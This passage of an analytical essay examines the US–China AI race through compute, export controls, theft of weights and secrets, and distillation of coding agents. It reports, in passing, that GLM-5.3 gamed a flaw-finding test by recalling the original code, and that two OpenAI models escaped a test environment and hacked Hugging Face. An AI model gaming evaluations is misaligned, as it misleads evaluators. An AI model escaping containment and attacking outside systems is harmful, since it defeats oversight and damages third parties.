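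Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes a more direct check, in which the security company Irregular planted flaws in publicly available code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had reconstructed some of the original code from memory, which can reveal where the flaw is. Irregular has seen American models do this too, so it is more a reason to distrust the test than to rate Chinese developers lower.

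Cost is harder to compare, because it favours Chinese models on some measures and not on others. K3.1 Pro costs a fifth as much per token as Claude Fable 5.1, but the saving would disappear if it needed five times as many tokens to finish a job. K3 also got its published scores at its highest and most expensive setting. AISI avoided this problem by comparing pairs of models on tasks that both always solved. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

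But a company can set a low price to win customers, and prices don't show how many chips a developer needs to run its own agents. That number would determine whether an agent met the superhuman coder's limit of 5% of compute.

### Why agents make chips matter more

A chip shortage hurts developers more once agents do the engineering, because it then limits how many agents they can run as well as how many experiments.

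Suppose two developers have the same model, but the larger has 100,000 chips and the smaller has 20,000. Each chip can run ten agents, and each experiment uses 100 chips for a day. Both developers use a fifth of their chips for agents and the rest for experiments.

| | Larger developer | Smaller developer |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 100,000 | 20,000 |
| Agents | 200,000 | 40,000 |
| Experiments a day | 800 | 160 |
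| Days to run 16,000 experiments | 20 | 100 |

The smaller developer can't catch up by moving chips between running agents and testing what they write. To run as many agents as its rival, it would need all 20,000 of its chips, leaving none for testing.

By the earlier rule of thumb, the smaller developer would do about 48% as much research as the larger if both had the same number of human researchers, but only 20% as much if agents did all the work. The 20% figure is close to a worst case, because 200,000 agents would duplicate one another's work more than 40,000 would, and the smaller developer could choose its 160 daily experiments more carefully. Halving the compute that every agent and experiment needs would cut the smaller developer's time from 100 days to 50, though the larger developer could then copy the method and finish in 10.

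Training increasingly uses chips in the same way, because reinforcement learning in effect runs agents on huge numbers of tasks. Qian cites an estimate that reinforcement learning and other late-stage training will take 55% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute by late 2026, up from about 5% in early 2024.

She also notes that at the end of 2025 DeepSeek had only a twentieth as many employees as Anthropic. Coding agents could make up for this, but only if DeepSeek has the chips to run them. Large models make this harder. K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and the setup Mozilla describes for serving it uses at least 64 AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware.

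### How much compute China has

AI 2027 puts China's share of the world's AI compute at 12%. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a 2025 survey by Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, found a similar share, with about 15% of the computing power it counted in China and 75% in the United States. The survey covered only 10–20% of the world total, and owners in both countries have reasons to keep their machines secret.

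The ratio in that survey is five to one, as in the example above, but it compares countries. Several competing developers split the American total and also use it to serve their customers around the world. If Beijing concentrated its chips in one project, as it does in AI 2027, that project might have a much smaller disadvantage against any one American company.

Chinese developers can buy Chinese chips, import the foreign chips that Washington allows, use smuggled ones, or rent chips in data centres abroad. Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in a study for the Center for a New American Security, estimated that about 140,000 AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, though the true number could have been from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.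 Both figures are old, but they suggest that smuggling once supplied roughly as many chips as Huawei, China's largest chip designer.

After K3 came out, the White House accused Moonshot of using Nvidia chips covered by the export ban, Inc. Russia reports. If that is true, K3 is weaker evidence than its admirers assumed of what a Chinese company can do without American chips.

American controls have mainly covered shipments of hardware, so a Chinese company could use restricted chips by renting them from a data centre in another country. This is difficult to police because the chips never enter China.

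The US government has both tightened and loosened its rules on legal chip sales to China. It first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia then designed weaker chips that stayed within the limits, and the government tightened the limits. In April 2025 it stopped sales of one such chip, the H20, but reversed the decision within months. That December President Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the much more powerful H200, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government. Chinese officials have also discouraged some purchases, and in 2025 they urged companies not to buy certain Nvidia chips that US rules still allowed.

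### Electricity

China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian doesn't expect this to decide the race, though some people do. Industry uses almost two-thirds of China's electricity, and more power doesn't help a developer that has no chips to run. Cheap power makes it easier to run older, less efficient chips, which eases the chip shortage a little. Electricity would matter much more if China could make or buy as many advanced chips as it wanted, because American companies might then run short of power first.

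### Do export controls work?

Supporters of the controls can point to Chinese developers' shortage of compute. Qian identifies the supply of advanced chips and memory as the binding limit. The shortage gives researchers at Chinese companies less freedom to try new ideas, which also makes it harder for those companies to recruit people from American laboratories. Moonshot's releases fit this account. Mowshowitz expected that after K3 it would be a while before the company could again improve by making its model so much bigger, and K3.1 Pro is the same size as K3. He thinks selling China more compute in response to its progress would be self-defeating.

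Critics reply that the chip shortage has led Chinese developers to use computing power more efficiently, and that the lag has shrunk while the controls were in force. The techniques that Brookings credits to the shortage are spreading. K3.1 Pro uses a form of sparse attention, as DeepSeek's V3.2 did earlier. The controls also give Chinese chipmakers a protected market, because a company that can't rely on Nvidia has a strong reason to buy from Huawei and adapt its software to Huawei's chips.

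The efficiency argument is weaker than it looks because American companies can also use the methods Chinese companies publish, and they have many more chips. The shrinking lag isn't good evidence against export controls either. Distillation may explain part of it, and nobody knows how short the lag would be if China could buy chips freely.

The argument about domestic chips is more serious, but it depends on timing. New chip factories take years to build and even longer to get running well, whereas a shortage slows research immediately. If an Automated Coder arrives in 2027 or 2028, Chinese developers will probably still be short of the chips they need to run it as their workforce. If it arrives in the late 2030s, the controls may by then have helped create a Chinese industry that doesn't need American chips.

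## Catching up by espionage

A Chinese developer without enough chips to train a superhuman coder could try to steal one, or the knowledge of how to build one. No confirmed theft of a leading company's weights has become public. Research know-how is much easier to take, and some has already leaked from American companies.

### Weights and secrets

Algorithmic secrets take up far less data than model weights. In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to AI 2027, Dean (2025) compares 2 terabytes of weights with 1 kilobyte of valuable research findings, or a few paragraphs of text. Dean writes that a thief of secrets has to move about a million times less data, but his figures imply two billion times less.

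Weights sit on guarded servers, and few of the people who use a model need to read the file. RAND (2024) points out that a company can let staff use a model through an interface that resists copying. Secrets are harder to confine because researchers need them to do their jobs. Dean estimates that about 1,000 people at the leading American company had broad access to its secrets in 2024 and could probably reproduce them from memory. A rival can get some of this knowledge by hiring those people.

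According to RAND, a thief with the weights needs only compute and knowledge of the model's architecture (how its parts fit together) to run it, and might be able to work out the architecture from the weights. The thief avoids the cost of training, which was a reported $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that anyone holding the weights could also strip out the model's safeguards.

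Algorithmic secrets let a developer that trains its own models get more out of its chips. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as estimated earlier, learning six months of secrets has the same effect as having about 1.7 times as many chips. A follower with a fifth of the leader's chips and algorithms that are six months out of date has about 12% of the leader's effective training capacity. Learning all the leader's secrets would raise that to 20%, and the remaining gap is due to having fewer chips. The real gain could be smaller, since many improvements help large models more than small ones.

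A well-placed spy may be more valuable in the long run than a single stolen file, because the spy can keep supplying secrets.

### Why a superhuman coder is a richer prize than a chatbot

A developer six months behind that steals a chatbot gets a product it would have matched in six months anyway. If it stole a superhuman coder instead, the coder would speed up its research during those six months, and it would keep that progress after the stolen model was out of date. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a 2025 opinion piece, argues for similar reasons that unreleased models built to automate AI research are especially valuable targets.

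The earlier example shows roughly how valuable such a theft could be. The leader is six months ahead when it gets a superhuman coder, which raises its overall rate of progress to 2.5 times the ordinary rate. Suppose the follower steals the coder the day the leader gets it, instead of building its own six months later. The table shows the gap a year later, in months of ordinary progress, between the models each company can build for itself.

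| Follower's compute | Gap without a theft | Gap with a theft on the first day |
|---|---|---|
| Enough to speed up as much as the leader | 15 | 6 |
| Too little, so it reaches only 1.5 times the ordinary speed | 21 | 18 |

The theft is worth nine months of progress to a follower with plenty of chips, but only three months to a follower with few. A theft three months after the leader's milestone is worth half as much, and a theft after six months is worth nothing because the follower has its own coder by then.

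The stolen copy also falls behind faster as the leader's progress speeds up. If the leader progresses at 2.5 times the ordinary speed, after two months the copy is five months of ordinary progress behind the leader's best model. At 13 times the ordinary speed, which the leader in AI 2027 reaches, the copy is more than two years of ordinary progress behind after two months.

*AI Security Priorities* warns that stealing model weights could erase years of technological advantage. The best Chinese models are only months behind, so a theft could erase years only if AI had already made the leader's research much faster.

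### RAND's five security levels

RAND's study introduced the scale that most people in the field use to discuss AI companies' security. RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them from leading AI companies, and sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and skill. A company at each security level should be able to stop the corresponding class of attacker.

| Level | Attacker | Budget | Length of operation |
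|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 | Days |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Up to $10,000 | Weeks |
| 3 | Major criminal groups and disloyal insiders | Up to $1 million | Months |
| 4 | Routine operations by foreign intelligence agencies | Up to $10 million | A year |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Up to $1 billion | Several years |

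The gap between level 4 and level 5, the highest level, is very large. A level 5 attacker has about 1,000 people, compared with about 100 at level 4, and some of its methods are years ahead of anything publicly known.

Dean gives companies separate security levels for weights and for secrets. To reach a given level for weights, a company must have a 95% chance of preventing the corresponding class of attacker from stealing them in under two months. For secrets, it must keep that attacker from learning more than a tenth of the most important 10 kilobytes of the past month's findings. A company can therefore be at level 4 for weights but level 2 for secrets.

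### The AI 2027 security forecast

Dean put start-ups such as OpenAI and Anthropic at level 2 for weight security in 2025, mainly because he assumed about 1,000 of their employees worked with the weights. Google might already have been at level 3. He expected the leading companies to reach level 3 in 2026, when their models would speed up AI research enough to make a lead over China worth guarding. The theft in early 2027 would push the leading American company to level 4. It would not reach level 5 until about the end of that year, even if the government made this a top priority.

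He expected secrets to stay much less safe. He thought a cheap and fairly amateur attempt to steal them might succeed in 2025, and that through 2026 the companies would still be unable to stop an attacker with $1 million. He expected them to reach level 5 for secrets only in 2028.

The main reason is that some employees leak secrets. Dean assumed that 0.5% of the staff with access to important secrets were leaking them to China in 2024, willingly or under pressure, and that this share would peak at 1% in 2026. That makes roughly five leakers among the 1,000 employees with access in 2024, and 20 among about 2,000 in 2026. After the theft, the company would cut access to 200 people, and one leaker would remain until August 2027. By the end of that year, about 100 people would have access and none would be leaking.

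The starting rate roughly matches the share of spies among the 1,000 most important people on the Manhattan Project. One wartime project is weak evidence about a modern software company, and no one outside the intelligence services could check the current figure.

Dean expected China to keep security for its own secrets at level 2 until the theft, because its companies published so much and were too far behind for leaks to help the United States. China would then tighten security quickly, partly for fear of sabotage, and reach level 5 for model weights a few months before the Americans.

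AI 2027 includes only one successful theft of model weights, mainly because AI progress is so fast that there is time for only a few months-long operations. Level 3 protection can't keep out a determined state, and security professionals polled by the forecasters largely agreed that a state would steal a leading American model before 2030. But the theft alarms Washington, which helps OpenBrain tighten its security. OpenBrain also closes many of the fast connections out of its data centres, so removing the 10-terabyte Agent-3 would take more than three months. American intelligence is confident that it would notice China preparing anything more forceful.

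### Doubts about a single theft

A researcher who commented on the scenario before publication later doubted that China would succeed only once. Limits on outgoing data work best when the file is huge, but developers have been moving towards smaller models with more reinforcement learning. If 10 terabytes take three months to remove, 1 terabyte takes about nine days. Thieves may also be able to shrink a model or take only what later training added to it.

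The researcher guessed that China would steal again, taking the results of that later training and probably the full weights too. The scenario has only three main models before December 2027, so two thefts would give China two of them. The researcher still thought a single theft was possible and found Dean's overall timetable vaguely plausible.

The scenario also had OpenBrain at level 3 by mid-2026. In August 2026 the AI 2027 forecasters judged that the real companies had not reached that level. They found it unclear how AI agents fit into RAND's classes of attacker, but thought neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was yet secure against such agents. They said security might look better if only model weights were considered.

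### The public record

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, and none seems to have come to light since. However, RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently, and cites leaks of a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

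The best-documented theft of know-how is by Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. For about a year from May 2022, he copied confidential files to a personal account. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the files covered Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. He took knowledge of how to build the machines that train models, not a finished model or a training recipe. A follower short of good hardware would want that knowledge too.

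While still at Google, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and founded another. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a document from his company about Google's computing platform: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. On 20 August the judge threw out the espionage counts, a partial reversal reported in Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Mint reports that the judge found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended, during the period in question, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government.

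Ding's trade-secret convictions stand, and in September the judge sentenced him to one day less than 12 months in prison. In October, the US government imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). He is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The case shows that an employee can keep taking valuable information for about a year and carry it to Chinese businesses, but it doesn't establish that the Chinese government was behind the theft.

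In the other prominent case, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, on 9 October. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), the complaint alleges that he hid a recorder in a conference room where executives often discussed unpublished research and strategy. OpenAI's staff found the device on 30 September, about two days after it was installed.

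Prosecutors claim that a former OpenAI engineer accused of planting a bug in an office was about to fly to Riyadh, and that a member of the Saudi royal family had urged him to join an AI initiative in Saudi Arabia, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data, according to Khaleej Times' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting bug in office* (2026).

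The case has since become less clear. The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* reports that prosecutors said in November they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. A week later a prosecutor told the court that investigators had found 540 recordings on one of his devices, including dozens of OpenAI meetings, and trade-secret material on his computer. The judge granted bail and said, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now." Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to intercepting oral communications, and his trial is due to begin on 20 January.

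Hackers have obtained technical know-how as well. The Cipher Brief reports that a 2023 breach of OpenAI's internal messaging system exposed details about the design of its AI systems.

State hackers seem to have become more interested in AI companies during 2026. In February Google (2026) said its threat analysts hadn't observed direct attacks on frontier models by the advanced groups that usually work for states. By September the same analysts reported that groups ranging from state-sponsored spies to extortion gangs had increasingly targeted private AI research and models in the second quarter, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*. SecurityBrief US reports that some had stolen models from organisations in healthcare, government, media and technology. These thefts show that thieves now consider models worth taking, but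 they aren't evidence that anyone has stolen a frontier model.

The public record probably understates the theft of secrets. A company can notice terabytes leaving its servers, but a researcher who describes a training method to a friend leaves almost no trace. Companies and governments also have reasons to keep quiet about thefts they discover.

### How likely a theft of weights is

Chinese state hackers are capable and persistent. The Cipher Brief lists breaches at Microsoft, the US State Department and American telephone companies, and reports that some experts think commercial security products can't protect any internet-connected system from such attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research indicating that AI data centres may not be able to withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

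A superhuman coder would also be hard to isolate. RAND notes that companies must keep commercial models online, which limits how far they can isolate them. An unreleased coding agent has no outside customers, but its developer would want to run hundreds of thousands of copies across its research, so the weights would have to be on many machines.

Defenders also have some advantages, and *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes two. The file of model weights is large, and a model's computation and output are largely predictable, so unusual activity should stand out. But a popular model handles an enormous number of requests every day, which gives a thief more traffic in which to hide the stolen data. The paper considers only one kind of theft and assumes that the attacker has no other way in, so a company would need other defences.

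Detection matters even when it comes too late to stop the theft. Dean expects the US government to learn of a stolen model within a month. China would then have to weigh the model's value against the likely retaliation and the tighter security that would make the next theft harder.

A stolen model is also of limited use without chips to run it. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* reports on leaked comments in which Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, told investors he needed 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model and could get only 16,000. OpenAI planned to run its automated research intern on about eight times as much effective compute as DeepSeek has in total. If DeepSeek stole that system and used all its chips to run it, it could do so at only about an eighth of the scale OpenAI planned.

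The chip shortage makes theft less rewarding but more tempting. Liang wanted the 200,000 chips for training, but a developer with stolen weights can skip that step and use its chips to run agents. It could also use the stolen model to train smaller ones that need fewer chips. Beijing could also pool chips. Transformer puts Huawei's expected 2026 capacity at 750,000 chips, nearly four times what Liang asked for, though every Chinese AI company needs a share.

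Secrets are very likely already leaking to Chinese developers, since many people know them and they are easy to carry. A theft of model weights before the end of 2027 is plausible, but the evidence is mostly expert opinion and past hacks of other kinds of target. Without far more chips, neither leaked secrets nor stolen weights would let a Chinese developer match the leader for long.

### What tighter security costs the leader

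Researchers work faster when they can use any model and discuss any result. Dean thought the leading companies would stay at level 2 through 2025 partly because they gained more from broad access to the weights than from restricting it. If a company shared its secrets with only 200 people, most of its other researchers couldn't build on its latest findings. The security professionals in the forecasters' polls tended to think that reaching level 5 would take more than six months, even if the government made it a top priority.

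OpenAI has acknowledged a trade-off between security and research speed. After two of its models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, the company said in July 2026 that it was introducing strict controls "at the cost of research velocity", according to Conger in *Autonomous Threat*.

The example of the stolen coder suggests how much the leader should be willing to slow down for better security. In the year after its milestone, the leader makes 30 months of ordinary progress. If security measures slowed it by 10%, it would lose three months, the same as it would lose to a theft by a follower short of chips. If the theft were only 50% likely and the measures were certain to prevent it, they would be worthwhile only if they slowed the leader by 5% or less. If a theft by a follower with plenty of chips were certain, the leader would lose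 nine months, so even a 30% slowdown would be no worse.

By this reckoning, export controls reduce the security the leader needs to protect its lead. But the calculation covers only research progress. A stolen superhuman coder would probably also be very good at hacking, so a government might accept a much larger slowdown to keep a rival from getting it.

Automation should make secrets easier to protect. If agents do most of the research, a company can manage with 100 people who know its secrets instead of 2,000. But the agents would then have much of the access those employees had, so the company would also have to secure itself against the agents.

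## Catching up by imitation

A developer can learn a lot from a rival's model without stealing anything. One way is distillation, which means training its own model on the rival model's answers. This suits coding well because a computer can check which answers are worth copying, but the developer must be able to use the rival's model.

### How to distil a coding agent

The imitator starts by collecting programming tasks, usually bugs in real software, with tests that pass only once the bug is fixed. It gives these tasks to the stronger agent and records the files the agent opens, the commands it runs, the errors it meets and the edits it makes in each attempt. This record is more useful than the finished code because it shows how the agent found the bug.

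The imitator then runs the tests, discards failed attempts and trains its own model to predict what the stronger agent wrote at each step. This can take little computing power. *SWE-Next* (2026) used eight Nvidia A100 chips to train on 3,700 records of work by Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5-mini. *SWE-Lego* (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model by imitation alone on 18,000 records, and the model fixed 52.6% of the faults in SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding test.

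Passing the tests is a crude filter, because tests can miss errors and a successful attempt may include mistakes that the agent later corrected. The SWE-Lego team therefore left the failed steps out of the training. In *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026), curating just 1,800 records more carefully raised success rates by up to 10.8 percentage points over ordinary filtering.

The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts tasks itself. In a common method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the student tries each task several times, and training compares each attempt's score with the group's average. If two of eight attempts pass, the average score is 0.25, and training makes the student more likely to repeat what it did in the two that scored above average. If all eight fail, every score equals the average and the student learns nothing from them.

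Imitation helps by getting the student model to succeed some of the time. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in mathematics. Distillation increased the range of problems that models could solve given many tries, and reinforcement learning made them more accurate on a single try. Distillation followed by reinforcement learning worked better than either alone, though the researchers could test the combination only on models with up to 3 billion parameters.

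### What transfers well and what doesn't

Copying a larger model can make a coding agent worse. *SWE-OPD* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a small Qwen model on unfiltered work records from a model three times its size. The small model's score on SWE-bench Pro, a hard coding test, fell from 35.9% to 34.5%. When the small model did the work itself and the larger one graded every token it wrote, the score rose to 39.4%. A likely reason is that a model trained only on another model's attempts gets no practice in recovering from its own mistakes.

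A Chinese company can't use this better method on Claude or GPT because the method depends on the probabilities the teacher assigns to individual tokens. Companies selling access to closed models don't reveal the necessary information, according to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* The Chinese company can use the method with open-weight teachers or its own larger models.

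The results also depend on the student model's size and the task's difficulty. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares DeepSeek's R1 with Qwen models trained on R1's outputs. The sizes in the table are active parameters, the ones a model uses for each token. MATH and AIME are mathematics tests, and GPQA covers advanced science.

| Model | Size | MATH | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
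| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 97.3% | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 94.3% | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 93.9% | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 92.8% | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter student nearly matches its teacher on MATH but scores more than 20 points lower on the other two tests, so an imitator that checked only MATH would conclude it had copied almost all of the teacher's ability.

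Training on the output of American models produced a similar pattern, with larger gains on easy problems than on harder ones. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on reasoning written by GPT, Claude and Gemini models. The model scored 52–55% on easy mathematics, compared with 3% for the same model trained only on questions and final answers. On harder problems it scored 12–16%, compared with 11%.

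A student model can also learn to give better answers without learning to reason better. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026), distillation raised a model's accuracy on medical questions from 81.8% to 84.2%, while the share of faulty steps in its reasoning rose from 22.8% to 30.6%. A coding agent with this weakness might do well on short tasks but fail on long ones, where each step depends on the last.

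Epoch AI guesses, from evidence it calls patchy, that distillation lets a developer match a broad range of abilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. If distillation let a developer do with one training chip what would otherwise take four, a tenfold disadvantage in training compute would shrink to a factor of two and a half. The developer would still have only a tenth as many chips for running its agents.

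In *How distillation is used today*, the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert says he thinks distillation is becoming less important. He finds it most useful for getting a model started in a new field, after which the developer still has a lot of work to do. More of a model's ability now comes from reinforcement learning, where the model being trained has to generate its own attempts. Lambert adds that the strongest model often isn't the best one to distill from.

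### Can an imitator overtake its source?

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that "the Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us," according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

He is right about pure copying, but developers rarely stop there. Reinforcement learning rewards a student model for solving the task, whether or not the teacher could have solved it. According to Interconnects, for example, Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was for a time ahead of the larger Opus, largely because Anthropic had distilled it well from versions of Opus.

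To overtake a rival in general ability, a developer would need better methods of its own or more compute, but imitation could make that easier by first bringing it close to the rival. Imitation matters more once models help with research because, as Wildeford points out in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, a distilled model can improve the imitator's starting position for the next generation. A copied coding agent could write the code for experiments that the original agent's developer never tried.

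### The accusations of 2026

Distillation is common and isn't in itself illegal. According to Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Elon Musk acknowledged at a trial that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and said AI companies generally do this to one another. OpenAI's terms of service restrict using its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's require permission to do so. Sokhansanj thinks a trade-secret claim would probably fail in an American court because any customer can get such outputs. Using false accounts to get around a ban might break computer-fraud law.

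American companies object mainly to the scale of the distillation and the use of fraudulent accounts. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that in June Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign that used more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June.

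The table shows Anthropic's counts. The amounts of text assume 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, the range Interconnects used for Moonshot and MiniMax.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5–4 billion |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34–85 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130–325 billion |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 290–720 billion |

For comparison, the American open model Olmo 3 was trained on about 20 billion tokens of example answers at the equivalent stage. Interconnects concludes that MiniMax and Moonshot collected enough tokens to improve their models meaningfully, while DeepSeek's total was negligible. The number of tokens is a rough guide, though, since Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion can be enough to distil R1.

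Coding was a main target. Anthropic reported that Moonshot and MiniMax both tried to copy Claude's skill at coding and using tools. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, and such grades can serve as scores for reinforcement learning.

OpenAI made its accusation in a February memo to the House committee on China. Yusuf Mahmood, who later testified to the committee, quotes the memo's description of "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" used by DeepSeek and others. Just Security reports that OpenAI told the committee DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and were systematically collecting outputs. Google cited an attack of 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare.

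On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named six Chinese AI companies in an advisory: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026), the agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how the companies develop AI. They said DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for training costs left out the cost of distilled data, and that Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus. They thought the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation campaigns, but didn't accuse it of directing them.

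CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the agencies accused Moonshot of using 18 American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, to train Kimi K2 and K3. The claim about Fable 5 is in doubt, because Lambert had argued in August that the model came out too late to have had much effect on K3. The agencies and Lambert could both be right if Moonshot collected Fable 5's answers but had little time to use them.

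None of the six companies responded to requests for comment. Javaheri and colleagues note that DeepSeek's researchers had rebutted a similar accusation about R1 in 2025. According to AP, China's Commerce Ministry called the American claims groundless and accused Washington of "anxiety and double standards". It also threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. The Foreign Ministry attributed China's progress to technological self-reliance.

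### Main cause or one of several?

In November, Reuters published the most detailed independent review of Chinese practice, which NDTV carried as *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*. After examining more than 300 papers, patents, job notices and other documents, it found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industry. In one project, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for teams of agents working on programming problems, then used the plans to help train a smaller model.

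A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The official also said that at talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese regulators defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no firm commitment.

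The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) agrees with the official, finding in a joint report that much of China's apparent progress rests on extracted capabilities. America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that the steadiness of the lag is a sign of copying. If Chinese companies copy each new American model and release the result a few months later, they will always be a few months behind.

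A steady lag has other possible explanations. Developers who read the same papers and see the same products would also trail by a fairly constant amount of time. Epoch AI guesses that the lag has been stable because the gap in compute has been roughly stable too.

The differences between Chinese companies are also hard to explain if copying is the main cause of their progress. DeepSeek makes some of China's strongest models, yet Anthropic counted about 90 times as many exchanges with Claude from MiniMax as from DeepSeek. Anthropic could count only the use of Claude that it detected, so DeepSeek may have copied more from other models. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, thinks copying is useful but far from the main driver, and that Chinese laboratories would manage without it.

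On this evidence, distillation has probably shortened the lag, especially in coding, where several companies concentrated their efforts. The public evidence doesn't establish that distillation is the main reason the lag has shrunk. The exchange counts measure how much the companies collected, and nobody outside them knows how much it improved their models.

### Papers, products and people

Chinese developers have also learned from American models that anyone could download. In 2023 the start-up 01.AI briefly topped a ranking of open models with a system that used some technology from Meta's LLaMA. The Straits Times' *China's rush to dominate AI comes with a twist* reported in early 2024 that Chinese companies relied almost entirely on underlying American systems.

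The American laboratory Thinking Machines has also used text generated by a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, in an early stage of training its Inkling model, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*.

A developer can reconstruct a method from a product and a few public hints, and knowing that the method works helps it decide where to spend its effort. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several labs produced their own within months, some with several times less compute. Epoch AI also cites a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

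Announcing a superhuman coder would have some of this effect even if its owner published nothing else. But imitators would still have to find out which methods work. MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more of their compute on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that they can't simply copy other developers' methods.

By hiring a rival's researchers, a company can learn things that it couldn't learn from the rival's products. At present this probably helps American companies more, because most Chinese researchers who go to the United States stay there. Epoch AI suggests that pay is one likely reason. A junior research scientist earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Even after adjusting for lower prices in China, the American salary is worth about twice as much.

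Recorded Future (2025) judged that the United States still had an advantage in international AI talent, partly because of immigration, but that the immigration advantage was declining. Researchers who return home take general skill and judgement as well as any secrets they know, and the skill and judgement stay useful after the secrets are out of date.

### What Chinese laboratories have added

DeepSeek introduced GRPO, the method of comparing a group of attempts. Earlier methods often trained a second model to estimate how well an attempt should score. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves the memory and compute the second model would need. Javaheri's team at Oxford used GRPO in their experiments, and *SWE-Ladder* (2026) lists SWE-RL, a project for training coding agents, among the method's other users. Developers in either country who train coding agents with GRPO are using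 a method invented in China.

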